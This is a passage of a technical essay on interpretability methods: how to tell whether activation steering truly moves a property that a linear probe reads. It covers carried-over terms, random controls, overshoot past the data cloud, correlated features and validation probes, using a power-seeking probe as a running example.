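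The jump at the next layer is about what the carried-over term would produce, since only one layer has processed the steered activations. The later decline in Wav2Vec2 is harder to interpret. Later layers may have cancelled the vector, or it may have remained but been nearly orthogonal to the last probe's weights. The last probe was also weak, classifying about 40% of the male recordings as female even without steering. Calculating $\alpha (w_r \cdot v)$ at each layer would help distinguish these explanations. A large value with an unchanged score would mean that later layers had offset the vector's contribution.

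### Subtracting the carried-over term

For a linear probe that reads the residual stream directly, a researcher can subtract both the unsteered logit and $\alpha (w_r \cdot v)$ from the steered logit. If the researcher steered at several layers, the second term includes every vector added up to layer $r$. A remainder near zero means the intervening layers neither raised nor lowered the logit, and a negative remainder means they lowered it. The vector carried through the residual stream may still affect behaviour, because the model's output layer also reads it, but its effect on the probe isn't evidence that it does.

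The formula is exact if the residual stream itself is not rescaled, which is usually the case because transformers normalise only the input to each component. It fails if the probe reads activations after normalisation, as may happen at the last layer. Suppose the probe has no bias and reads activations divided by their length, and the steering vector is as long as the activation and at a right angle to both it and $w$. Adding the vector leaves $w \cdot h$ unchanged but makes the activation 1.41 times as long. Dividing by this greater length moves a logit of −3 to −2.12, which raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.107 even though the vector added nothing in the probe's direction.

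A safer procedure is to add $\alpha v$ by hand to the unsteered activation at layer $r$, then apply the same normalisation and probe to the result. The difference between this score and the unsteered one is the change that the intervention guarantees. Any further change in the real steered run comes from the model.

Zhao did this at the steered layer and found that the guaranteed part was 123% of the measured rise in cosine, so the actual rise was smaller than the arithmetic predicted. Zhao attributes the shortfall to the model's own computation. But that computation can't cause a shortfall if the text is fixed and the activation is read exactly where the vector is added, because the model hasn't yet computed anything from the vector. Zhao also found that the total displacement of the activation at that layer had a cosine of only 0.62 with the steering vector. Adding only the vector would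 give 1, which suggests that the reading included other changes.

Zhao also reports that the guaranteed part vanishes at later layers, so that the entire rise five layers later comes from the model. This is doubtful, because the displacement still had a cosine of 0.42 with the steering vector at that depth and 0.18 at the last layer, which would be expected if the vector were still present while other changes accumulated. The figures come from a single-author preprint on two small models. The procedure is useful, but it should include the carried-over vector at later layers.

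### Random directions

Comparing the steering vector with a random vector is informative at later layers, though not at the steered layer, because adding any large vector disturbs the layers that follow. If a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and positions, raises the probe score at a later layer about as much as the steering vector does, the rise is a general effect of disturbing the model.

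This comparison is fair only if the directions have the same length. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that directions of different lengths push the model by different amounts at the same coefficient. It rescales them so that one unit always equals the gap between the classes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which steers models that write code, sets the steering strength relative to the length of the activations and includes random directions and a baseline without steering.

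Steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker matched directions by their side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. They steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions and looked at the questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent. On these questions, the steering vector raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, and these increases grew with stronger steering. Without this control, they would have been attributed to the steering vector.

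*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) moved a robot-control model's activations equal distances along different directions and measured the physical result. The best probe-based directions changed quantities such as the height of a mug by 9 to 13 millimetres, while random directions changed them by less than 2. Both of these studies measured behaviour, which cannot be worked out in advance by arithmetic.

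A control needs more than a few random directions. At the steered layer, one random direction shifts every question's logit by the same amount, so the shift will be significant in a statistical test across questions even if its sign was due to chance. The relevant sample is therefore the set of directions. This problem may affect Zhao's finding that random directions lowered the cosine at a middle layer by 0.007, with $p < 0.0001$ across 105 paired responses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used 200 random directions in a related test, which removed a direction from the activations and measured the loss of accuracy. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and removing a high-variance direction might reduce accuracy whatever it encodes. The 200 directions were therefore chosen so that the variance along each was within 20% of the variance along the probe direction. Removing the probe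 direction reduced accuracy more than removing any of them.

Even when a steering vector raises the score more than random directions do, we can't tell from that which property moved. When Zhao steered with a vector for a sceptical persona, the last-layer cosine for the concise persona reached 0.121, almost as high as the 0.124 from the concise persona's own vector. Random directions gave 0.103.

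### Unsteered positions

Another way to remove the carried-over term is to steer at some tokens and read the probe at a later one. For the charity question, the researcher could add the vector only while the model processes the director's offer, then read the probe at the last token before the answer. The researcher adds nothing at that position, so any change in its activation must come through attention.

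Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used this arrangement to study whether models can detect which part of their input was altered. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the tokens of one of them. The vector represented a concept in half of the trials and was a random vector of the same length in the other half. A linear probe then predicted which sentence was altered from the last token of the prompt. When the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, the probe was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

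The same study shows the limits of this control. In networks with random weights, a probe just after the list identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time when the added vector was eight times as long as a typical activation, compared with 11.5% without the vector. After another 256 tokens, the figures were 21.5% and 10.9%. Attention therefore passes on traces of a large disturbance even in a network that has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues trained their probes to find those traces, so a probe trained on power-seeking in unsteered runs should be less sensitive to them. Still, a changed score at an unsteered position is stronger evidence if adding random vectors at the same tokens does not produce it.

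### Text the steered model has written

In free generation, the steered model writes different words, which can change the score in addition to the vector itself and the resulting changes in later layers. The classifier scores of Raval and colleagues could reflect all three. Bourrel and colleagues avoided the problem by applying their probes to the part of the model that processes the recording, which is the same with or without steering.

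Replaying the steered model's response through the unsteered model isolates the effect of the words, and replaying the unsteered response with steering switched on completes the comparison. The average logits might look like this:

| | Unsteered model's response | Steered model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Read without the vector | −3 | −0.5 |
| Read with the vector | 2 | 5 |

In the ordinary comparison, the score rises by 8, from −3 to 5. The new words alone account for 2.5 of this, and the vector alone accounts for 5. The remaining 0.5 appears only when the two are combined, because later layers can react differently to the vector when the words are different.

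If the probe reads the steered layer, a replay is unnecessary. For a given text, the activation at that layer is the unsteered activation plus $\alpha v$, so subtracting $\alpha (w \cdot v)$ from the steered logit gives the score that a replay would produce. Any remaining change in the score is due to differences in the text.

Replays become less reliable at high steering strengths, since the steered text may be garbled and unlike anything in the probe's training data. If the model samples its words at random, two unsteered responses to the same question will differ, so each cell of the table should be an average over several responses.

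## Does crossing the probe's boundary put an activation in the target region?

Crossing the probe's boundary does not necessarily put an activation in the target region. A linear probe assigns everything on one side of its boundary to the behaviour, however far away, but the target region fills only part of that side. Strong enough steering can move an activation across the boundary, through the target region and out the other side, while the same-layer logit keeps rising.

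The probe can assign a steered activation a probability near 1 of belonging to the target class even if the activation is unlike any the model produces without steering. The probe can't distinguish these activations from real members of the class because it was trained with only two labels and none for activations that resemble neither class.

### How far past the target?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* defines a coordinate that makes overshoot easy to see. It projects each activation onto the line through the two class averages. If $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages and $v$ is the unscaled mean difference, the activation's position on the line is

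$$c = \frac{2\,(h - \mu) \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The average activation without the behaviour is at $c = -1$ and the average with it is at $c = +1$. Adding $\alpha v$ raises $c$ by $2\alpha$.

Suppose the power-seeking activations have a standard deviation of 0.3 on this coordinate, the other activations have the same spread around −1, and both follow a bell curve. If the two classes are equally common, the best probe for this coordinate has a logit of $2c/0.3^2$, or about $22c$. An activation that starts at −1 then moves as follows:

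| Steering strength | Position $c$ | Standard deviations from the target average | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 6.7 short | −22 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 short | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 | nearly 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7 past | 67 | nearly 1 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 16.7 past | 133 | nearly 1 |

At $c = 6$ the activation is about 17 standard deviations past the target average, and its logit is six times that of a typical power-seeking activation. A power-seeking activation would almost never occur this far out, where the bell curve for that class is about $10^{60}$ times lower than at its peak. The logit is still high because it compares the two classes, and the curve for the other class is lower again by a factor of about $10^{58}$.

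An activation can also cross the probe's boundary without reaching the target region. At $c = 0.1$, the activation counts toward the target rate but is still three standard deviations short of the target average, in a gap where unsteered activations are rare.

A value of $c$ is hard to interpret without knowing how spread out each class is. The thesis uses the discriminability index $d'$ to measure how well the classes separate. This is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation, which in the example is $2/0.3 = 6.7$. If the standard deviation were 1, $d'$ would be 2, and an activation at $c = 6$ would be five standard deviations past the average instead of 17.

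In the thesis, values of $c$ above 1 represent a stronger form of the behaviour, so an activation at $c = 6$ would be very power-seeking. For this to hold, the line must match how the model represents the behaviour, the same direction must work for all inputs, and distance along it must encode strength. Unsteered data can't confirm the last condition at $c = 6$, because there are no unsteered activations there.

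### Which distance to use

The projection coordinate also does not measure displacement perpendicular to the line. The thesis illustrates this with two classes whose projections onto the line overlap heavily, even though a linear classifier separates the classes fairly well.

We can build such a case in two dimensions, with the target average at (1, 0) and the other class's average at (−1, 0). Each class has a standard deviation of 3 along one diagonal, (1, 1), and 0.2 along the other, (1, −1). Along the line through the averages, $d'$ is 0.94. Along the narrow diagonal, which a good probe would use, it is 7.1. An activation at (1, 3) has $c = 1$, the same as the target average, but along the narrow diagonal it is more than 10 standard deviations from that average, and the probe assigns it to the other class.

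Distance to the target average does register sideways movement, but it treats all directions alike. The activation at (1, 3) is 3 units from the target average. So is one at (3.1, 2.1), which lies along the cloud's long axis and is perfectly typical. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d_M = \sqrt{(h - \mu_+)^\top \Sigma_+^{-1} (h - \mu_+)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the mean and covariance of the target class. The formula measures each displacement in standard deviations of the target class along that direction, which gives 10.6 for the first activation and 1 for the second.

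The Mahalanobis distance works well if the cloud is roughly an ellipsoid. If the target activations formed a ring, their average would be in the empty middle, and an activation there would have a distance of zero by either measure. The distance to the nearest few unsteered activations would show the problem, because they would all be a full radius away. But unless the researcher compares only with target activations, an intervention that does nothing would score very well, because an unsteered activation from the wrong class also has close neighbours. The result also depends on how many activations the researcher has collected, since a sparse sample makes every new activation look isolated.

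All three measures behave oddly when there are many coordinates. Take 1,600 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical activation is then about 40 units from the average and about 57 from any other activation. An activation placed exactly at the average is abnormal because it is closer to all the others than they are to one another. A large overshoot along one coordinate also adds little to the distance. Moving an activation 17 standard deviations out along that coordinate raises its distance from the average only from 40 to 43. This increase is detectable when compared with the spread of unsteered distances, which vary by only about 0.7 in this example. The researcher should therefore compare steered distances with those of held-out unsteered activations from the target class, and treat unusually small distances, as well as unusually large ones, as a warning.

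### Curved data: the Curveball experiment

Raval and colleagues tested overshoot on artificial data before steering any language model. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere (in general a higher-dimensional one), used a random linear map to embed the sphere in a 512-dimensional space, and added a little noise. They set the sphere's radius to 10 divided by the curvature, and varied the curvature from 0.1 to 20. A straight step from one patch to the other stays close to the surface of a large sphere, where the patches are nearly flat, but soon leaves the surface of a small one.

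They then moved points from one class toward the other, by ordinary straight-line steering and by Curveball steering, at strengths from 0 to 20. They measured the distance to the average of the target class and the average distance to the nearest points in the training data. Below a curvature of about 2, the two methods did about equally well. Above about 8, ordinary steering failed badly because it pushed points off the surface, and it got worse as steering strength increased. Above 10, Curveball's points were about three times closer to the nearest training points than ordinary steering's were. On distance to the target average, Curveball did as well as ordinary steering or better in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength.

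Straight lines do fail, but the experiment exaggerates how much of the failure comes from curvature. Raising the curvature also shrinks the sphere, while the range of strengths stays the same. Before the random mapping, the sphere has a diameter of 2.5 at a curvature of 8 and a diameter of 1 at a curvature of 20. A step longer than the diameter ends outside the sphere in any direction, so some of the failures come from steps that are too large for the data. A flat patch that shrank in the same way would also produce overshoot. The strengths also aren't equivalent between methods, because Curveball's are in its own polynomial coordinates. Comparing each method at its best strength, or at equal distances moved, would separate the effect of curvature from that of step size.

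Real activations may not curve this much. For four behaviours, including power-seeking, Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. For 500 random pairs per behaviour, they divided the length of the shortest path through the learned space by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, so they concluded that the space is curved. But their formula measures the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates, while the path length depends on how the network stretches those coordinates when it reconstructs the activations. A flat space that the network stretched threefold would give a ratio of 3 everywhere. The ratios are therefore weak evidence of curvature, although differences between pairs within one behaviour are harder to explain by uniform stretching.

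### Stopping at the edge of the cloud

If overshoot is the problem, an obvious remedy is to choose a strength for each activation that keeps it inside the cloud. *In-Distribution Steering* does this. It collects activations at the last token of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour unprompted by any supplied answer, which fits the definition of the target region used here. It reduces their dimension with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and computes Mahalanobis distances to the target class. The edge of the region, $\epsilon$, is the distance that 95% of target activations fall within. The method then uses the largest strength that satisfies

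$$d_M(h + \alpha v)^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

The left side is quadratic in $\alpha$, and the solution is the larger root. If there is no real root, the steering line misses the region, and the method moves the activation to the closest point on the line.

Suppose the target cloud is two-dimensional, with its mean at the origin and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With $\epsilon^2 = 6$, the target region is a circle of radius 2.45. Steering along the first coordinate moves an activation at (−6, 1) into the region at a strength of about 3.8 and out again at about 8.2. An activation at (−6, 3) never enters, because even at its closest point, (0, 3), it is 3 from the origin. A probe that uses only the first coordinate, with its boundary at −3, would classify both activations as target at any strength above 3.

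The method uses the largest allowed strength, so whenever the line passes through the cloud, the steered activations land at its far edge. They are still inside the target region, but farther from the average than about 95% of real target activations. Two other choices weaken the guarantee. The cloud describes activations at the last token of a prompt, but the method sets a strength at every token position. The distance also excludes any part of the steering vector that lies along directions the dimension reduction dropped.

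The paper compares the method with contrastive activation addition at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which sets the strength from the error that a linear probe predicts and leaves some activations alone. These are the average steering scores over seven datasets, where higher is better:

| Model | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Fixed, 1.5 | Fixed, 1 |
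|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In-Distribution Steering has the best average on five of the six models, but this is weak evidence that staying inside the cloud helps. In all six models, the fixed strength of 1.5 did better than the fixed strength of 1, so the fixed vectors were apparently too weak on average, and their low scores don't come mainly from overshoot. A comparison with fixed strengths of 3 or 5 would have tested the idea better. The limit also doesn't guarantee a good result. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the method scored −0.49 with Qwen-2.5 7B, while the weaker fixed vector scored 0.07. The paper's stronger claim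 is about text quality. It reports that the method achieves the best balance between steering and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the resulting text is.

### Paths that follow the data

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) directly measured what happens to a model's output as an activation leaves the region where the data lie, which neither of these studies shows. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers have a natural order, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for weekdays and months were loops, while those for letters and ages were open.

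They then replaced the model's activation with points along two kinds of path from one average to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday. One path was a straight line and the other followed the fitted curve. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day.

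To quantify this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's unsteered output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. For output probabilities $p$ and the closest natural probabilities $q$, the distance is

$$-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when the two match. They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, and checked whether those activations lay along the curve fitted to the data. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that they lay exactly on it.

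| Task | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | $R^2$, straight path | $R^2$, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The curved path kept outputs closer to natural ones on every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The figures for ages are odd, though. By the formula, an average distance of 5.21 means the sum is typically about 0.005, so even the curved path would produce outputs that barely resemble natural ones. Either that is true or the published figures use a different scale, but the comparison between paths holds in both cases.

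Both paths end at the same average, so these results don't cover overshoot past the target, but they are relevant to intermediate steering strengths. Along the straight line, the logit of a linear probe that separates Friday from Tuesday changes at a constant rate, so it doesn't show where the model's answer is neither day. The finding may matter less for power-seeking, which has two possible answers with no natural order, because there may be no correct path between them.

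### Accuracy on the activations that steering creates

A probe's 98% score on held-out questions measures its accuracy on unsteered activations. Steering produces different activations, so the probe must also be accurate on those before it can be trusted to judge them.

Jeong and colleagues give a physical example using OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In a simulator, they trained a linear probe to read a mug's current height from the model's activations. On held-out runs, the probe explained 96% of the variation in height for a white mug and 97% for a second mug. They then executed sequences of eight movements, some chosen by the model but most altered versions of its choice, and compared the probe's readings from before the movements with the mugs' heights afterwards. The share of variation explained fell to 64% and 62%. Adding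 a term that depends on the movements raised it to 95% and 96%.

The model normally chooses its movements from the same activation that the probe reads. A linear probe can therefore learn what usually happens next without separating the effect of the situation from that of the movement. Jeong and colleagues note that extra terms are needed only when the movement departs from the model's own choice. Steering causes such departures because it changes the movement while the situation stays the same. When they steered along the weights of the accurate height probe to raise the mugs, the median effect was to lower them by about 2 millimetres.

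In a language model, too, a steered activation can cross the probe's boundary without reaching the target region if steering moves it along a direction in which unsteered activations hardly vary. Suppose the standard deviation along that direction is 0.01 and the probe's weight there is 5. The direction then typically changes an unsteered activation's logit by about 0.05, too little to affect held-out accuracy. A steering vector that moves activations by 2 units along it adds 10 to the logit. Training gave almost no information about whether the weight should be 5, 0 or −5, but the probe's output now depends mainly on it. Penalising large weights during training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

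One remedy is to test the probe on perturbed runs. For the power-seeking questions, the researcher could add many vectors at several strengths, record which answer the model gives each time, and check how often the probe predicts that answer. Jeong and colleagues did something similar by executing 31 altered movement sequences at each of 404 states. Testing the probe this way removes the main attraction of using it on steered activations, which is not having to measure behaviour. But the researcher needs to do this only once for a range of interventions, and can then use the probe within that range.

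### Does leaving the cloud matter?

Someone who only wants the model to answer differently may not care where its activations are. If steering makes the model decline the charity's bank account, in coherent text and with no loss elsewhere, it hardly matters that no unsteered run has produced the same activation. The later layers may still respond sensibly to activations far outside the range they normally receive. Raval and colleagues' results on real models partly support this view, because straight-line steering sometimes changed behaviour more than Curveball did, even though it had left the surface in their artificial data. However, they don't report how far the steered activations were from the cloud, so we don't know whether straight-line steering succeeded with activations outside it.

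In the reverse test of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, activations that produced natural outputs tended to lie near the data. But they searched only within 32 of the directions in which the data vary most, so they could not have found any activations outside those directions that work equally well. Even with this restriction, the path for ages strayed well away from the curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.47.

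The reply is right about steering as a tool, but it doesn't justify using the probe score as evidence. A researcher who has already shown that behaviour changes cleanly doesn't need the score to show it. Without that result, the score has to serve as a proxy for behaviour, and the link between them was established on activations inside the clouds of training activations, so it may not hold for steered activations outside them.

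An experiment could settle how much an activation's distance from the target cloud matters for a given model. The researcher would vary that distance while holding the same-layer probe score fixed, for example by adding a second vector parallel to the probe's boundary. The experiment would need many such vectors, since any one might affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to distance. The researcher would then compare how often the model gives the power-seeking answer, how coherent its free text is and how well it does on unrelated tasks. If these stay the same at every distance, leaving the cloud is harmless over the range tested. If they worsen with distance, the researcher should report the distance beside the score. Measuring distances at later layers too would show whether the activation returns to the model's usual range before the model answers.

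## Did the target property move, or something correlated with it?

In the charity question, the power-seeking answer accepts an offer and the other declines it. If most of the questions follow this pattern, a probe that detects acceptance will predict power-seeking well, and its score will rise whenever steering makes the model more likely to accept offers. The steered activations may also land inside the target region, because most of the unsteered power-seeking activations come from acceptances too.

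Acceptance is then a correlate of the label, meaning a different property that tends to occur with it. Other common correlates are answer letter, topic, length and tone. Shuffling the letters controls for answer letter, and pairing two answers to the same question controls for topic. Pairing does not control for acceptance, length or tone, because these can differ between the two answers.

### Why the probe and the steering vector agree

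A probe and a steering vector built from the same labelled activations pick up the same correlates of the target property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with random noise of variance 1. The first averages 1 for power-seeking answers and −1 for other answers. The second averages 3 for acceptances and −3 for refusals. In the training data, 90% of power-seeking answers are acceptances and 90% of other answers are refusals.

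The acceptance coordinate then averages $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 2.4$ among power-seeking answers and −2.4 among the others, so the mean difference is

$$\Delta\mu = (2,\ 4.8)$$

The mean difference, (2, 4.8), lies mostly along the acceptance coordinate. A Fisher discriminant divides each entry by the within-class variance, which is 1 for power-seeking and 4.24 for acceptance, so its weights are about (2, 1.13). Adding the mean difference once raises the logit by $2 \times 2 + 1.13 \times 4.8 = 9.4$, of which 5.4 comes from acceptance. Adding (0, 4.8) instead would leave the power-seeking coordinate unchanged but still raise the "power-seeking" score by 5.4. Accuracy on held-out questions doesn't reveal this problem, because the same correlation holds there.

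In this example, the probe uses acceptance because it improves accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlate even when the target's own coordinates give 100% accuracy. The proof covers maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues long enough on separable data.

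Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (4, −1) are power-seeking and (−1, −1) and (−4, 1) are not, with acceptance again as the second coordinate. The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with the nearest activations 1 unit from the boundary. Tilting the boundary by 45 degrees, so that both coordinates have equal weight, increases that distance to 1.41. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives acceptance as much weight as power-seeking, even though half of each class accepts and the two labels are uncorrelated. A probe can pick up a second property this way if it matches the label in the borderline cases. Balancing the labels in a dataset makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

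Kumar and colleagues criticised methods that remove a concept, such as gender, by deleting a probe's direction from the activations. If the direction is tilted, deleting it damages other features as well. In their experiments on four datasets, one such method removed more of the features needed for the main task as correlations grew stronger, until the classifier did no better than chance. Steering along a tilted direction similarly moves the correlated feature along with the target.

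### Control tasks

An earlier check tests whether a probe is memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Research on interventions now uses that word in another sense, so we can call the difference the control gap.

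"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on a control task that gave each word a random label, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap was larger on the second, so the two measures ranked the layers differently.

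Other researchers have questioned control tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues asked why memorisation should count against a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit every probing task because they guard against memorised pairings of words and labels.

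For judging steering, the bigger limitation is that an ordinary control task doesn't reveal when a probe is detecting a correlate of the target property. A probe that detects acceptance rather than power-seeking might still score 90% on power-seeking labels and 50% on random ones. That 40-point gap wouldn't show that the activations encode power-seeking, although Barez and colleagues write that a large gap indicates that activations encode the target property.

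A researcher can instead design the control around a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's chain of thought into another run would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe could learn only each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

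For power-seeking, the researcher would shuffle the labels among the acceptances and, separately, among the refusals. In the two-coordinate example, a control probe trained on these labels could still reach 90% accuracy from acceptance alone, so the real probe would have to beat that. Doing so would show that it uses something besides acceptance, but not whether steering had moved acceptance or that other feature.

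### Validation probes

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures the target and the correlate separately, with a "validation probe" for each. The probes are trained on data that the intervention never uses and in which the two properties are independent.

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 labelled answers for training them:

| | Acceptances | Refusals |
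|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 450 | 50 |
| Not power-seeking | 50 | 450 |

Keeping 50 answers from each cell makes the properties independent. In the two-coordinate example, a Fisher discriminant for power-seeking trained on this subset has weights of (2, 0). Adding the original steering vector raises its logit by 4 instead of 9.4. A probe for acceptance has weights of (0, 6), and its logit rises by 28.8, so the vector mostly increases acceptance.

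This method discards 80% of the data. If every power-seeking answer were an acceptance, it would leave nothing to train on, and the researcher would have to write new questions in which declining is the power-seeking answer. For example, the director might ask the model to hand back control of the bank account.

Canby and colleagues score an intervention by comparing the validation probes' output probabilities with the intended ones. Their measure of difference is the total variation distance,

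$$\delta(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Completeness measures how fully the target property takes its intended value:

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the target probe's output after the intervention, and $P^*$ puts all the probability on the intended value. If the probe gives power-seeking a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. When the intervention is meant to remove a property with $k$ possible values, $P^*$ is uniform over them, and Canby and colleagues multiply the distance by $k/(k-1)$ so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1.

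Selectivity measures how little the reading of another property changes:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min_i p_i,\ \max_i p_i)$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities before the intervention and $m$ is the largest change they allow. Suppose the probability of acceptance moves from 0.8 to 0.5. The change is 0.3, and the largest possible change is 0.8, from 0.8 to zero. Selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$.

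They average both scores over the test activations and combine the averages, $C$ and $S$, into a harmonic mean that they call reliability:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S} = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.625}{0.9 + 0.625} = 0.74$$

An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but might have almost no completeness. The ordinary average of the two scores would then be about 0.5, while their harmonic mean would be nearly zero.

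These scores use probabilities, so they saturate. A non-target logit can fall from 10 to 5 while selectivity stays at 0.99. A validation probe's score at the steered layer still includes the change that the intervention guarantees. Selectivity also covers only the properties that the researcher measures. If they train a probe for acceptance but none for tone, a vector that changes the tone may appear perfectly selective.

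### Six interventions on BERT

Canby and colleagues tested their measures on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural. The non-target property was whether a non-subject noun just before the gap, here "keys", is singular or plural.

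They took sentences from a collection of more than a million from Wikipedia, using 40% for the interventions, 40% for the validation probes and 20% for testing. They made the two properties independent only in the validation data. They deliberately left the correlation in the intervention data because researchers can't always remove it in practice.

In the final layer, the validation probes predicted the grammatical number of the subject with 99.4% accuracy and that of the other noun with 88.4%. About 82% of the other nouns in the test set are singular, so 88.4% is only about six points better than always predicting "singular". A probe that responds weakly to the non-target property can miss damage to it, which makes the steering look more selective than it is.

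Two of the interventions share the same classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the subject's number, deletes that classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats the process. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to push each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. RLACE, another linear method, also deletes information. Fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack alter activations to change the output of a nonlinear probe. These are the final-layer results at each method's most reliable setting:

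| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Change the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Change the number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Change the number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Most of the difference between these methods does not show up in the target score alone. FGSM reached a completeness of 0.89, but it also changed the reading of the other noun by an average of 60% of the largest possible amount. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a trade-off in which a more powerful intervention may change the target more fully but can also do more damage elsewhere. It is then hard to tell whether the change to the target or the other damage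 altered the model's behaviour.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them needs a different explanation. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. When INLP removes number, it therefore creates activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on, whereas AlterRep's activations have a natural counterpart in the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". They suggest this mismatch may explain INLP's low completeness.

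The same worry applies to AlterRep's perfect score, though less strongly. The validation probes are trained only on unaltered activations, and a sentence with "boys" may not produce the activation that AlterRep creates.

The results above use nonlinear validation probes. With linear ones, the methods ranked similarly, but all three linear interventions had lower selectivity. A linear probe can't use information that a linear intervention leaves unchanged, so it is the stricter check on whether a steering vector has moved a correlate.

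Canby and colleagues also passed the altered final-layer activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often BERT still ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one. Accuracy was 98.62% without an intervention. It generally fell further as reliability rose, mostly because completeness rose. AlterRep reversed nearly every answer at most settings.

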